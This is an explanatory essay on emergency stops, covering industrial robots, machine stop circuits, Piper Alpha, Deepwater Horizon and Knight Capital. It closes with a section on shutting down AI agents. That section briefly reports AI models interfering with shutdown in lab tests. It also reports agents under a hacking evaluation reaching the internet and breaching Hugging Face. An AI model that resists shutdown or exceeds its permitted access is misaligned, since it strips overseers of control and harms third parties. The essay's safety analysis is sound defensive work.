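The nine men in the pilot experiment knew exactly what to look for, an overrun, which happened in about one movement in eight. A technician absorbed in a repair might not notice the robot moving. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that failing to notice may be a bigger problem than reacting slowly. The pilot experiment did not report how often people missed an overrun. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision*, which also had nine male participants, was designed to count misses and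 measure overrun distance, but its abstract gives no figures for either.

Working conditions also affect how far a robot moves before someone responds. *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested five students and four industrial workers who monitored a robot while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they responded when the other task was more demanding, when the light was dim (10 lux) or when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Increasing the light above 100 lux made no difference.

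Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, describe the 25 cm/s speed limit for robots working beside people as arbitrary, but a Japanese recommendation of 14 cm/s came from an experiment. Eleven participants held down a button that should have raised a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They let go after an average of 0.53 s, and the researchers added two standard deviations to get 1.42 s. At 14 cm/s, the arm moves 20 cm in that time, which is about as close to the arm as the researchers expected a worker's face to be.

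In 1.42 s, an arm moving at 25 cm/s would travel 36 cm. At the 17 cm/s limit Beauchamp recommends, it would travel 24 cm. Some responses would take longer than 1.42 s, because the standard deviation of about 0.45 s is so large compared with the average that the times must have a long tail. If they follow a lognormal distribution, about 4% of responses would take longer. These distances also exclude the distance the robot needs to stop.

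A lower speed helps less if people respond by moving closer. Helander and Karwan describe another Japanese experiment, in which students stood as close to an approaching arm as they judged safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s and only 1.3 cm at 14 cm/s. At those distances, the faster arm would have reached them in 0.42 s and the slower one in 0.09 s. Students in a laboratory may be bolder than factory workers, but a speed limit still needs to be combined with a minimum distance.

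### Switches that stop when the hand lets go

An enabling switch avoids the search for a button. The person holds it, usually on the teach pendant, for as long as the robot is allowed to move. The common type has three positions:

1. Released: the robot cannot move.
2. Pressed halfway: the robot can move if the person also gives a movement command.
3. Squeezed all the way: the robot stops.

After squeezing the switch fully, the person has to release it completely before pressing it halfway again. Otherwise, relaxing a clenched hand could set the robot moving.

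A three-position enabling switch stops the robot whether a startled person drops the pendant or grips it harder, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which they will do. A simpler dead-man switch, which has only the first two positions, stops the robot when the hand opens but lets it continue if the hand clenches. In either case, an emergency stop button does nothing until the person makes a separate movement to press it.

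The Japanese experiment with the 0.53 s average tested something close to releasing an enabling switch. Helander and colleagues describe the participants as pressing a stop button, but Helander and Karwan's fuller account says they released a button they were holding. The average therefore includes the time to notice the movement but no time to reach for a control. An enabling switch cannot shorten the time to notice unless the person is startled into reacting.

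A worker who doesn't notice a danger will keep holding the enabling switch at the halfway position, and the switch gives no direct control to a colleague who sees the danger first. Nobuhiro, Hidaka and colleagues argue in *Emergency Stop Switch and Enabling Switch* that machines need both devices because their safety functions differ. They work for a switch manufacturer, but their argument holds wherever more than one person might have to stop the robot.

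### When the stop is missing or nobody uses it

On 26 July 1994, a labourer at a Massachusetts scrapyard was clearing debris from a running conveyor, alone on a platform 25 feet (7.6 m) above the ground, when the belt pulled his arm into a pulley. He had no emergency stop within reach, and a stop device elsewhere was missing its red button, according to *Massachusetts Laborer Dies When Caught in Conveyor Machinery at Scrap Metal Business*, a report for NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute.

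A co-worker heard the victim shouting but did not know how to switch off the conveyor, and the victim could not explain because they had no common language. The co-worker fetched someone else, who ran about 100 yards to the operator's booth, and the operator stopped the conveyor. The victim died of his injuries.

NIOSH recommended installing stop buttons along the conveyor or a stop cable running its whole length, and training everyone who works near a machine in how to stop it. A cable might have let the trapped man stop the belt himself. But it would probably not have prevented the first injury, so NIOSH also recommended installing guards and switching the conveyor off before anyone clears it.

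Many robot accidents also happen when someone works on a live machine. In *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines*, Hoshi and Sugimoto (2015) report that 18 of the 23 people killed by industrial robots in Japan from 2000 to 2009 were troubleshooting live machines. Sudden unprogrammed starts, uncontrolled movement and machines that nobody had stopped accounted for 145 of the 170 robot cases in an earlier set cited in *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots*.

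People may fail to stop a robot because it already appears to have stopped. Helander and Karwan list five kinds of halt, including a fault, the end of a job and a pause while the program waits for some condition. These can look the same from outside, but a paused arm may start again at any moment. In an experiment they describe, participants judged it completely safe to pick up a dropped part while the robot paused for three or four seconds. The researcher thought they should have switched the robot off.

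Reviews of machinery accidents contain little about emergency stops. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts of machinery* (Chinniah, 2015) examined 106 accidents in Quebec, 75 of them fatal. The main causes included easy access to moving parts, missing guards and failure to lock machines off during maintenance. In many cases, the worker was entirely inside the danger zone and had almost no chance of avoiding harm, so better stop buttons might not have helped.

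Chinniah also summarises a review of 457 accidents with automated machinery in France, where emergency stops, lockout procedures and other preventive measures were present in 20% of cases. This combined figure does not show whether anyone pressed a stop. In an American review of 592 fatal incidents in which a machine should have been locked off, nobody had attempted the lockout procedure in 70% of cases. Lockout is a planned shutdown, but the finding suggests that people often fail to stop a machine even without time pressure.

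Nobody knows how often people use an emergency stop when they should, because successful stops are rarely recorded. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people facing a dangerous movement, 900 press the stop in time and avoid injury. Another 40 press it too late, 60 never press it, and all 100 of them are injured. An investigator who sees only the injuries would conclude that 40% of people used the stop and that it never worked, when 94% of the whole group used it and 90% avoided injury by doing so.

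Modern control systems could allow better estimates by recording every press. The records would have to distinguish real emergencies from tests, accidental presses and use of the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch. They would still omit cases where someone should have pressed it but did not, unless the plant also recorded near misses.

### Who is allowed to stop production

A stop also interrupts production, which may make people hesitate. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil through pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha. Both kept producing after the first explosion, Claymore for about an hour, which probably helped keep oil flowing into the fire.

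Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that senior staff on the two platforms were unprepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs. They had working controls and could learn about the fire by radio. But shutting down meant losing their own production because of a fire elsewhere, and they were also in contact with managers onshore. An earlier shutdown would not have removed the gas already in the pipelines, whose rupture did much of the damage. The delay is therefore clearer evidence that staff hesitated than of how many lives a quick stop would have saved.

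A rule that names who must shut down and what event requires it reduces this hesitation. For connected platforms, the rule could require an immediate shutdown after a confirmed major fire on any of them. The manager would then not have to predict how the fire might spread or ask whether the lost production was acceptable.

Some factories give every worker the authority to stop the line. On assembly lines that follow Toyota's system, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. Workers can therefore report a possible defect early without having to justify stopping the line. But this delay would be dangerous in an emergency, so a person trapped in a machine needs a control that acts immediately.

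Frequent use of the stop cord would show that workers feel free to report defects, but not necessarily that they would shut down a machine to protect someone. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would have to compare injuries at similar factories before and after they gave workers the authority to stop the line. Simply comparing factories with each other could mislead, because those that encourage workers to stop the line may also have better training and maintenance.

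### When a stop is worth its cost

If a stop would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability of harm if the machine keeps running, H is the cost of that harm and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose an injury costs $500,000 and a stop costs $500 in lost production. The worker should stop the machine if the probability of injury is above 500 / 500,000, or 0.1%. If the stop comes soon enough to prevent the injury in only half of cases, the threshold is still just 0.2%.

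Hoshi and Sugimoto likewise conclude that a person in doubt should stop early, because the harm from a late press may be irreversible. Their conclusion assumes that stopping is safe. For a car in fast traffic or a reactor that needs cooling, C also has to include the danger of the stop itself.

A penalty for false stops changes the worker's calculation. Suppose that the worker gives the injury and the lost production their full weight, but also expects a reprimand for a needless stop and would pay $10,000 to avoid it. With F for this personal cost, the worker stops only if:

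p × H > C + (1 − p) × F

The chance of injury at which the worker presses the stop rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is $5,000, ten times the cost of stopping, but the worker lets the machine run.

Helander and colleagues use *signal detection theory* to connect such costs to missed hazards. Dangerous movements usually look more alarming than safe ones, but some safe movements look just as alarming as dangerous ones, so the worker has to choose how alarming a movement must look before they press the button. A higher threshold means fewer false stops but more missed hazards.

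As an illustration, suppose that one unusual movement in 1,000 is dangerous. How alarming the movements look follows a normal distribution in each group, and the average for dangerous ones is two standard deviations higher. With the costs above, the best thresholds for the worker give these results:

| Result per 1,000 unusual movements | No penalty | Personal cost of $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
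| Chance of missing the dangerous movement | 16% | 70% |
| False stops | about 160 | about 6 |
| Cost of false stops | $79,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected cost of injuries | $79,000 | $350,000 |

The penalty more than doubles the total cost, even without counting the reprimands. But a manager could easily think the penalty had worked, because false stops would fall by 96% almost immediately, while the extra injuries might take years to become noticeable.

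Real workers would probably respond less strongly. Helander and colleagues note that people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory predicts. By their formula, a worker who shifted only halfway towards the best threshold would still miss 58% of dangerous movements.

Better lighting, clearer signals or more practice could make dangerous movements easier to recognise. If this increased the difference between the two averages from two standard deviations to three, a worker facing the penalty would miss 31% of dangerous movements instead of 70%. A worker with the poorer signals but no penalty would still miss only about half as many. A factory that wants people to use its emergency stops therefore has to accept some needless stops. It can reduce the lost production time by speeding up safe restarts, and it can investigate false alarms to improve the signals without blaming the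 person who pressed the button.

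## How a stop command halts a machine

After someone presses an emergency stop, the machine has to interrupt whatever drives the hazardous motion, and the motion has to end before it reaches anybody.

### From the button to standstill

Take a motor-driven machine with a red, mushroom-shaped stop button. While the machine runs, a small control current flows through closed contacts behind the button. This current holds shut a *contactor*, a heavy-duty switch that feeds power to the motor. A press then has these effects:

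1. The button pushes a rigid shaft, which forces the contacts apart.
2. The control current stops, the contactor's electromagnet lets go, and a spring opens the contactor.
3. The motor loses power and the machine coasts to a halt. In some designs, the drive brakes the machine first and the contactor opens afterwards.
4. A latch holds the button down, so the contacts stay open after the person lets go.
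5. Someone resets the button by twisting or pulling it, or with a key. The machine stays still until a person gives a separate start command.

The shaft of an emergency stop button is rigid because the contacts it opens can weld together. Matsumoto, Takeshita and colleagues explain in *Ergonomic Operational Requirements of Emergency Stop Switches* that international standards rule out springs and other elastic parts between the button and the contacts, so that the force of the hand breaks the weld. With a spring in between, the button could go all the way down while the contacts stayed closed.

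Without the latch, the machine would be ready to run again as soon as the operator's hand lifts. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, who work for the switch manufacturer IDEC, many switches still in use let the contacts open without the latch engaging if someone moves the button in an unusual way.

### Why the circuit is normally closed

Pressing the stop button in a normally closed circuit interrupts the current, which stops the machine. A broken wire, a loose terminal or a failed power supply interrupts the current in the same way, so these faults also stop the machine. If pressing the button instead closed the circuit to send a stop signal, a broken wire would disable the button without anyone noticing.

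Suppose the wire breaks once in 20 years on average and the plant tests the stop button once a year. In a normally open circuit, a break would go unnoticed for six months on average, so the button would not work about 2.5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to 0.2%. In a normally closed circuit, the same fault would cause one unnecessary stop every 20 years.

Some faults can keep the motor running after someone presses the stop button. If something crushes the cable and its two wires touch, the current bypasses the button. The contactor can also weld shut, which keeps the motor running even though the control current has stopped. Designers of dangerous machines therefore often use two separate circuits and two contactors in series, so that either one can cut the power. A monitoring relay compares them and blocks the next start if their states don't match. Without this comparison,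 a failed contactor could go unnoticed until the other one failed too, because the working one would still stop the motor.

### Cutting power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the drive afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
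| 0 | Loses drive power immediately | off | yes |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses drive power | off | yes |
| 2 | Brakes under control | on | no |

A category 2 stop suits short pauses in production. It is unsuitable for an emergency because the drive stays powered, so a fault in the control system could set it moving again.

Category 0 is the simplest stop, but it can be more dangerous than category 1. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) gives two examples that need a category 1 stop. A machine with a lot of inertia keeps moving for a long time without power, so braking stops it sooner. A machine with a lot of friction may stop so abruptly that an unstable load falls over, so the drive has to slow it more gently.

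For example, a carriage moves at 2 m/s with a box on it that is 2 m tall and 0.5 m wide. If the power goes off, friction slows the carriage at 5 m/s² and it stops within 0.4 m. But a uniform box that cannot slide tips over when the deceleration exceeds gravity multiplied by its width and divided by its height:

9.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 2.45 m/s²

A controlled stop at 2 m/s² keeps the box upright, but the carriage travels 1 m before it stops and would hit someone standing 0.7 m ahead. Cutting the power would stop the carriage in time but could tip the box onto them. No stop category avoids both hazards, so the designer has to secure the box, lower the speed or keep people further away.

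Cutting the power can also release a load, such as one held by an electromagnet. Hoists avoid this with brakes that electricity holds open and a spring closes when the power is cut.

A category 1 stop relies on the drive to brake the machine, and the drive may be the part that is faulty. A timer can limit this problem by cutting the power once the braking should have finished. Even with the timer, a heavy roller that normally brakes in 3 s could turn at full speed for those 3 s and then coast for another minute.

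### Priority, reset and span of control

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stop functions, requires a stop command to override every other function and operating mode. Resetting the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, a US government guide to an older European law, describes similar rules, under which a machine's selected operating mode takes priority over every other control except the emergency stop. A technician who has switched a machine to maintenance mode can still use the emergency stop.

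ISO 13850 also covers the span of control, the machinery that one button stops. An engineer quoted by Control Design recommends choosing the span by considering which machines people can see from the button, how they would recognise a hazard, and how a stop would affect production and neighbouring hazards. The span can be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines, and spans can overlap.

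A stop command that covers too little equipment may leave the danger in place. If a button halts a packing machine but not the conveyor that feeds it, boxes pile up and may fall on someone who has gone in to help a colleague. The European rules in NIST's guide require the stop to include any upstream and downstream equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. Piper Alpha had this problem on a larger scale because the connected platforms had separate controls and kept producing.

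A span that is too wide makes each stop more expensive, which may make people hesitate, and it may switch off something they need, such as ventilation. People also have to know what each button stops, particularly where two buttons a few metres apart stop different machines.

### How far away a safeguard has to be

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may supplement guards and other safeguards but must not replace them. A guard keeps people out of danger, and a light curtain stops the machine automatically when a hand breaks one of its beams. An emergency stop helps only after someone notices the danger, and a person trapped in the machine may be unable to reach it.

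The difference in time shows up in the formula that engineers use to position automatic safeguards, which comes from ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

- S is the minimum distance between the place where the safeguard responds and the hazard.
- K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches.
- T is the time from the safeguard's response to the end of the hazard, including delays in the sensor and controls as well as the machine's stopping time.
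- C is the distance that part of the body can move past the safeguard before it responds, for example a finger between two beams of a light curtain.

If a hand moves at 1,600 mm/s and the machine takes 0.4 s to stop, the hand travels 640 mm in that time. With an added allowance of 250 mm, a common value for two-hand controls, the safeguard has to be at least 890 mm from the hazard. The stopping time needs regular checks because brakes wear. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.5 s, the hand travels another 160 mm.

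The formula does not include human reaction time. Suppose there is no light curtain, and a colleague presses the emergency stop 0.7 s after a hand crosses the line where the curtain would have been. The hand moves 1,120 mm before the machine begins to stop and 1,760 mm by the time it stops, and few machines have that much space around them.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls C the "reaching distance" and adds calculations for moving machinery. It also defines T as ending when the machine achieves the intended reduction in risk, which may happen before every part has stopped. A cutter that has slowed to a harmless speed might meet this condition while still turning.

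### Hands faster than the standard assumes

The value of 1.6 m/s for K goes back to experiments that Lobl published in 1935. It is especially important for power presses, which stamp metal parts. Many of them close only while the operator holds down two buttons, which keeps both hands away from the press. The danger is an *after-reach*, in which the operator sees that a part has slipped, lets go of a button and reaches in to straighten it. Letting go makes the press stop, but the hand may reach the part before the press has stopped.

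NIOSH built a harmless imitation press to measure how fast people reach into a press. At random moments, the apparatus displaced the part and participants reached in as quickly as they could. The first study, *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations* (Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues, 1983), tested eight NIOSH employees who had never operated a press. A later study tested 60 machine operators. *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) compares the operators with nine male engineering students who used the same press.

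| Group | Average speed, high buttons | Average speed, low buttons | Share faster than 1.6 m/s (high, low) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 NIOSH employees | 1.32 m/s | 0.94 m/s | not reported |
| 60 machine operators | 1.45 m/s | 1.23 m/s | 40% of operators at least some of the time |
| 12 young men among the operators | 2.18 m/s | 2.09 m/s | 83%, 75% |
| 9 students | 1.59 m/s | 2.24 m/s | 56%, 89% |

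The figures for the first group average all 20 reaches that each person made with each pair of buttons. The figures for the other groups use only the fastest of four reaches, which makes those groups seem faster. The fastest reach matters more for safety, because an operator can lose a hand in a single reach. But the 40% is the share of operators who could exceed 1.6 m/s, so the share of all reaches above that speed was probably lower.

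The assumed speed is therefore close to an average for fast reaches, when it should be near the upper limit. Jensen and Stobbe point out that a distance based on the average speed would be too short for about half of the operators, who reach faster than that.

Speed also increased with distance. A hand starts from rest, so on a longer path it spends more of the time near its top speed. The students' results fit straight lines, which give average speeds of 1.8 to 2.0 m/s at 640 mm, depending on where the buttons were. At those speeds, the hand arrives after 0.31 to 0.35 s, while a machine with a response time of 0.4 s is still moving. Placing the buttons further away helps less than the formula suggests, because the hand moves faster over a longer distance. Jensen and Stobbe warn against applying these lines to operators in general, since the data come from nine young men.

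The allowance for C provides some protection, because a hand would have to average 2.2 m/s to cover 890 mm in 0.4 s. But that speed is still close to the averages for the young male operators, and C is meant to allow for reaching past the safeguard, so designers should not count on it to compensate for fast hands.

ISO describes the approach speeds in the 2024 edition as "time tested and proven in practical experience". It notes that other ways of approaching may be faster or slower, and excludes running, jumping and falling. A designer can therefore follow the standard and still choose a distance that a quick operator can cross before the machine stops. Adding a guard, or using a higher value for K, would be safer where young operators feed a press by hand.

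### When the command does not stop the hazard

A press can fail to end the danger for several reasons.

| Failure | What happens after the press | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welded contacts | Current keeps flowing | Rigid shaft and a second set of contacts |
| Detached contacts | The button moves but no longer reaches the contacts | Contacts that open when they come loose |
| Span too narrow | A connected machine continues | Wider span |
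| Stored energy | Motion continues without motor power | Brakes, pressure release, mechanical supports |
| Bypassed device | Current flows around the contacts | Monitoring, and removing the reason for the bypass |
| Stop relies on the failed system | The command never arrives | Separate power supply and signal path |

A normally closed circuit does not protect against contacts that detach from the button. The contacts often sit in a separate block behind the control panel. If the block falls off an ordinary switch, its contacts remain closed, so the machine runs normally but does not stop when someone presses the button. Matsumoto and colleagues describe a switch whose contacts spring open when the block comes loose. The switch is their employer's product, but it applies the same sensible principle as the normally closed circuit, that damage should stop the machine.

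After a stop command, energy can remain in a spinning flywheel, compressed air, hydraulic fluid or a raised load. On a mechanical press, the flywheel can still drive the press down after the motor is switched off, so the control system also has to disengage the clutch and apply the brake. Because of this stored energy, pressing the emergency stop does not make it safe to climb into a machine.

A normally closed circuit is easy to bypass because it only needs current. A short wire between two terminals makes a guard appear closed or a button appear unpressed. In a 2006 survey, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of safeguards on metalworking machines, at least temporarily. The share is probably much lower for emergency stops, because they rarely get in the way of everyday work as an interlocked door does, so people have less reason to bypass them.

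Accident data also suggest that missing safeguards are a bigger problem than broken ones. Dźwiarek's *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems* draws on reports of about 700 accidents in Poland from 1996 to 2002. Machine operation caused 144 of them, and 54 of those involved a faulty or inadequate control system. Twenty-two of those 54 (41%) caused death or irreversible injury, compared with 7 of the other 90 (8%).

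In 58% of the control system accidents, the machine lacked a safety function that might have prevented the accident, most often one that checked whether a guard was closed or a person was in the danger zone. Another 26% involved safety components that failed because the designer had chosen or built a system with too little resistance to faults. Software errors accounted for 6%. Workers had acted incorrectly in all the accidents Dźwiarek analysed, sometimes by trying to defeat a safeguard. He argues designers should expect such behaviour.

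These percentages do not give the chance that an emergency stop fails when someone presses it, because nobody counted the successful stops. A plant could estimate that chance from its own tests. Testing 25 similar buttons every month gives 300 results in a year, just enough to support a failure probability below 1% if every test succeeds. However, frequent testing wears out the equipment.

### Deepwater Horizon

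On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. They had misread a pressure test and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The remaining physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed, nearly 57 feet (17 m) tall. Its *blind shear ram* was designed to cut the drillpipe with blades and then seal the well.

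The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reconstructs the sequence from pressure data, witness accounts and a computer simulation.

| Approximate time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:51 p.m. | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:31 p.m. | The driller notices an unusual pressure difference |
| 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes a rubber seal around the drillpipe, but it leaks |
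| 9:47 p.m. | The crew closes at least one other seal, a pipe ram, which stops the flow |
| 9:49 p.m. | Gas already above the blowout preventer explodes on the rig |
| 9:52 to 9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button |

In the Macondo well accident, which killed 11 people, someone pressed the emergency disconnect button three to seven minutes after the explosion, about an hour after oil and gas began to enter the well. The button should have closed the shear ram and detached the rig so that it could move away, but there was no sign that it did either. The likely reason, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 1* (2014), is that the explosion had damaged equipment the button depended on, including the controls on the rig and the power and communication lines to the seabed.

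The blowout preventer also had an automatic backup designed to close the shear ram if the preventer lost power and communication from the rig, communication between its two control units, and hydraulic pressure. This resembles a normally closed circuit, since losing the connection triggers the stop. But a contactor needs only a spring to open, while the backup needed batteries to operate a valve and stored hydraulic pressure to move the blades.

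Both control units had wiring faults. In one, the faults had drained the battery that powered the valves. In the other, they made two coils that should have opened a valve together work against each other. A second battery had probably failed, which disabled one of these coils and let the other open the valve. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), written for the Board under contract, calls this battery failure "serendipitous".

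The backup therefore probably activated, but the drillpipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. The blades punctured it without cutting it completely, and oil began to flow again from a well that the crew had temporarily sealed. The pipe most likely buckled because pressure built up inside it after the crew closed the pipe ram. If so, the action that sealed the well also put the pipe where the backup could not cut it. About 33 hours after the explosions, a remotely operated vehicle triggered another emergency function for closing the shear ram, but this did not stop the flow either.

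Other investigators were less sure that the backup activated that night, but most of them reported before testing was complete. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers activation the most likely explanation, and its *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) still describes it as likely.

Pressing the disconnect button before 9:47 p.m. would have had a better chance of working, because the cables were presumably intact and the pipe had probably not yet buckled. It could still have failed, because the disconnect used the same type of high-pressure valve as the backup, and with power from the rig, the two miswired coils would probably have worked against each other. The other control unit might have closed the ram, since its valves worked in later tests and, with rig power, it would not have needed its drained battery.

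Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested the automatic backup before lowering the blowout preventer to this well or while it was on the seabed. The crew regularly closed and reopened the shear ram, but they used a low-pressure circuit that did not include the miswired valve.

A full test would not necessarily have revealed the faults either. The backup had four subsystems, any one of which could trigger it, and the crew could not test them separately, so a test could succeed with three of them not working. If each working subsystem fails independently 10% of the time, the backup fails to trigger once in 10,000 attempts with all four working and once in ten with only one. Even with only one, it would pass 90% of tests. Separate tests would reveal the failed subsystems but not the problem with the pipe, which could defeat all four because they closed the same ram.

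## Stopping trading software and AI agents

A computer can end a program in a fraction of a second because no moving parts have to slow down first. But a faulty program can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, and copies may be running on other computers. Ending the program also does not undo the payments and messages it has already sent or the changes it has made. The stopping time therefore lasts until all its instructions have stopped taking effect, which may be long after the program has ended.

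### Layers of a stop

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to software tools that let it carry out tasks such as placing an order or changing a file. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* warns that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can keep using its tools. Stopping an agent completely involves several layers.

| Layer | What it ends | What can continue |
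| --- | --- | --- |
| End the process | One running program | Other copies, and programs that restart automatically |
| Revoke credentials | Access to accounts and services | Work those services have already accepted |
| Cut network access | Contact with other systems | Work already handed to those systems |
| Cancel queued actions | Actions that are still waiting | Completed actions |
| Repair effects | Damage that someone can reverse | Everything else |

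Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so staff have to find out whether the payment is still pending. Suppose the agent has queued 600 payments and the payment system sends five a second. If staff stop only the agent, the payments continue for two minutes. If they also cancel the queue after 30 seconds, they prevent 450 payments and have to try to recover the other 150.

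The first layer becomes unreliable when there are many copies to stop. If a stop command works on each copy 99% of the time and there are 100 copies, the chance that all of them stop is only 37%, assuming the failures are independent. It is safer to control something that all the copies need. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security specialists recommend giving agents their own identities with limited permissions and sending their requests through a gateway that can detect unusual activity. Blocking the gateway would stop every copy's requests at once, but it would also stop other agents that use the gateway, including those working properly.

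The specialists also recommend credentials that expire. If credentials last an hour, an agent that nobody has managed to cut off loses its access after half an hour on average. With ten-minute credentials, the average is five minutes. This works like a normally closed stop circuit, since the agent loses access unless a service keeps renewing its credentials. But a fault in that service stops every agent that depends on it.

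The agent should not have access to the renewal service or the other stop controls, because Financial Express reports that AI models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

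The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to stock exchanges. Knight had installed new code on the router's servers for a trading programme that began that day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting, and on the missed server it activated the old code.

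The old code originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved that counting function in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the eighth server kept trading on orders it had already completed. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. This left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them.

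Signs of trouble appeared before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But several systems fed that account, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm when the account exceeded it, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. Like the operators at Milford Haven, they had to diagnose a fast-moving problem from a display that did not help them.

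### The fix that made it worse

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too, so more customer orders set off repeated trades.

Removing the most recent change failed here because the technicians were wrong about which servers were faulty, much as the operators at Three Mile Island were wrong about how much water was in the reactor. It was still a reasonable first guess, since the software had failed just after an update. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trading without a correct diagnosis, but it would also have interrupted legitimate orders, since the router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to accept that interruption,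 and the SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The table estimates what an earlier stop would have been worth, assuming that the positions and the eventual loss grew at a constant rate.

| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
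| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A team that noticed the problem, agreed to disconnect and did so within 5 minutes would have done well by the standards of the chemical plant drills, but would still have lost about $51 million. The loss might have been smaller, because the failed fix probably made the positions grow faster later.

### Limits that act before a person can

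The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, which Knight passed in less than a second at the average rate. No person could have responded in that time, but software could have blocked the next order if Knight had connected the limit to the router.

US rules already required such a connection. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. These controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under the rule.

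A check on orders leaving the router would have been especially useful. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the router should not buy 1,001, so a program that compares incoming with outgoing orders can detect the fault without identifying its cause. Knight had a control on prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

Automatic limits also have to count orders that are still open, which Knight's did not. Suppose a trading group has a limit of $2 million, holds shares worth $1.5 million and has sent orders for another $1 million. A check that counts only its holdings would allow further orders, even though the group will exceed its limit if the open orders go through. A limit high enough for the busiest legitimate trading also lets smaller errors through, so setting it is a compromise.

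The European Union also requires a manual stop, the fourth layer in the table of stops. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can only supplement automatic limits, because somebody has to decide to use it and it would not have undone Knight's completed trades.

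Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

### An attack that ended before the alert

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated and contained the incident, so the dates from 19 July onwards come from OpenAI alone.

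| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet, which they were not supposed to do |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end and the attack winds down |
| 13 July | The last reported intrusion into Hugging Face's systems takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
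| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and stops the evaluation |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work with the related research models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

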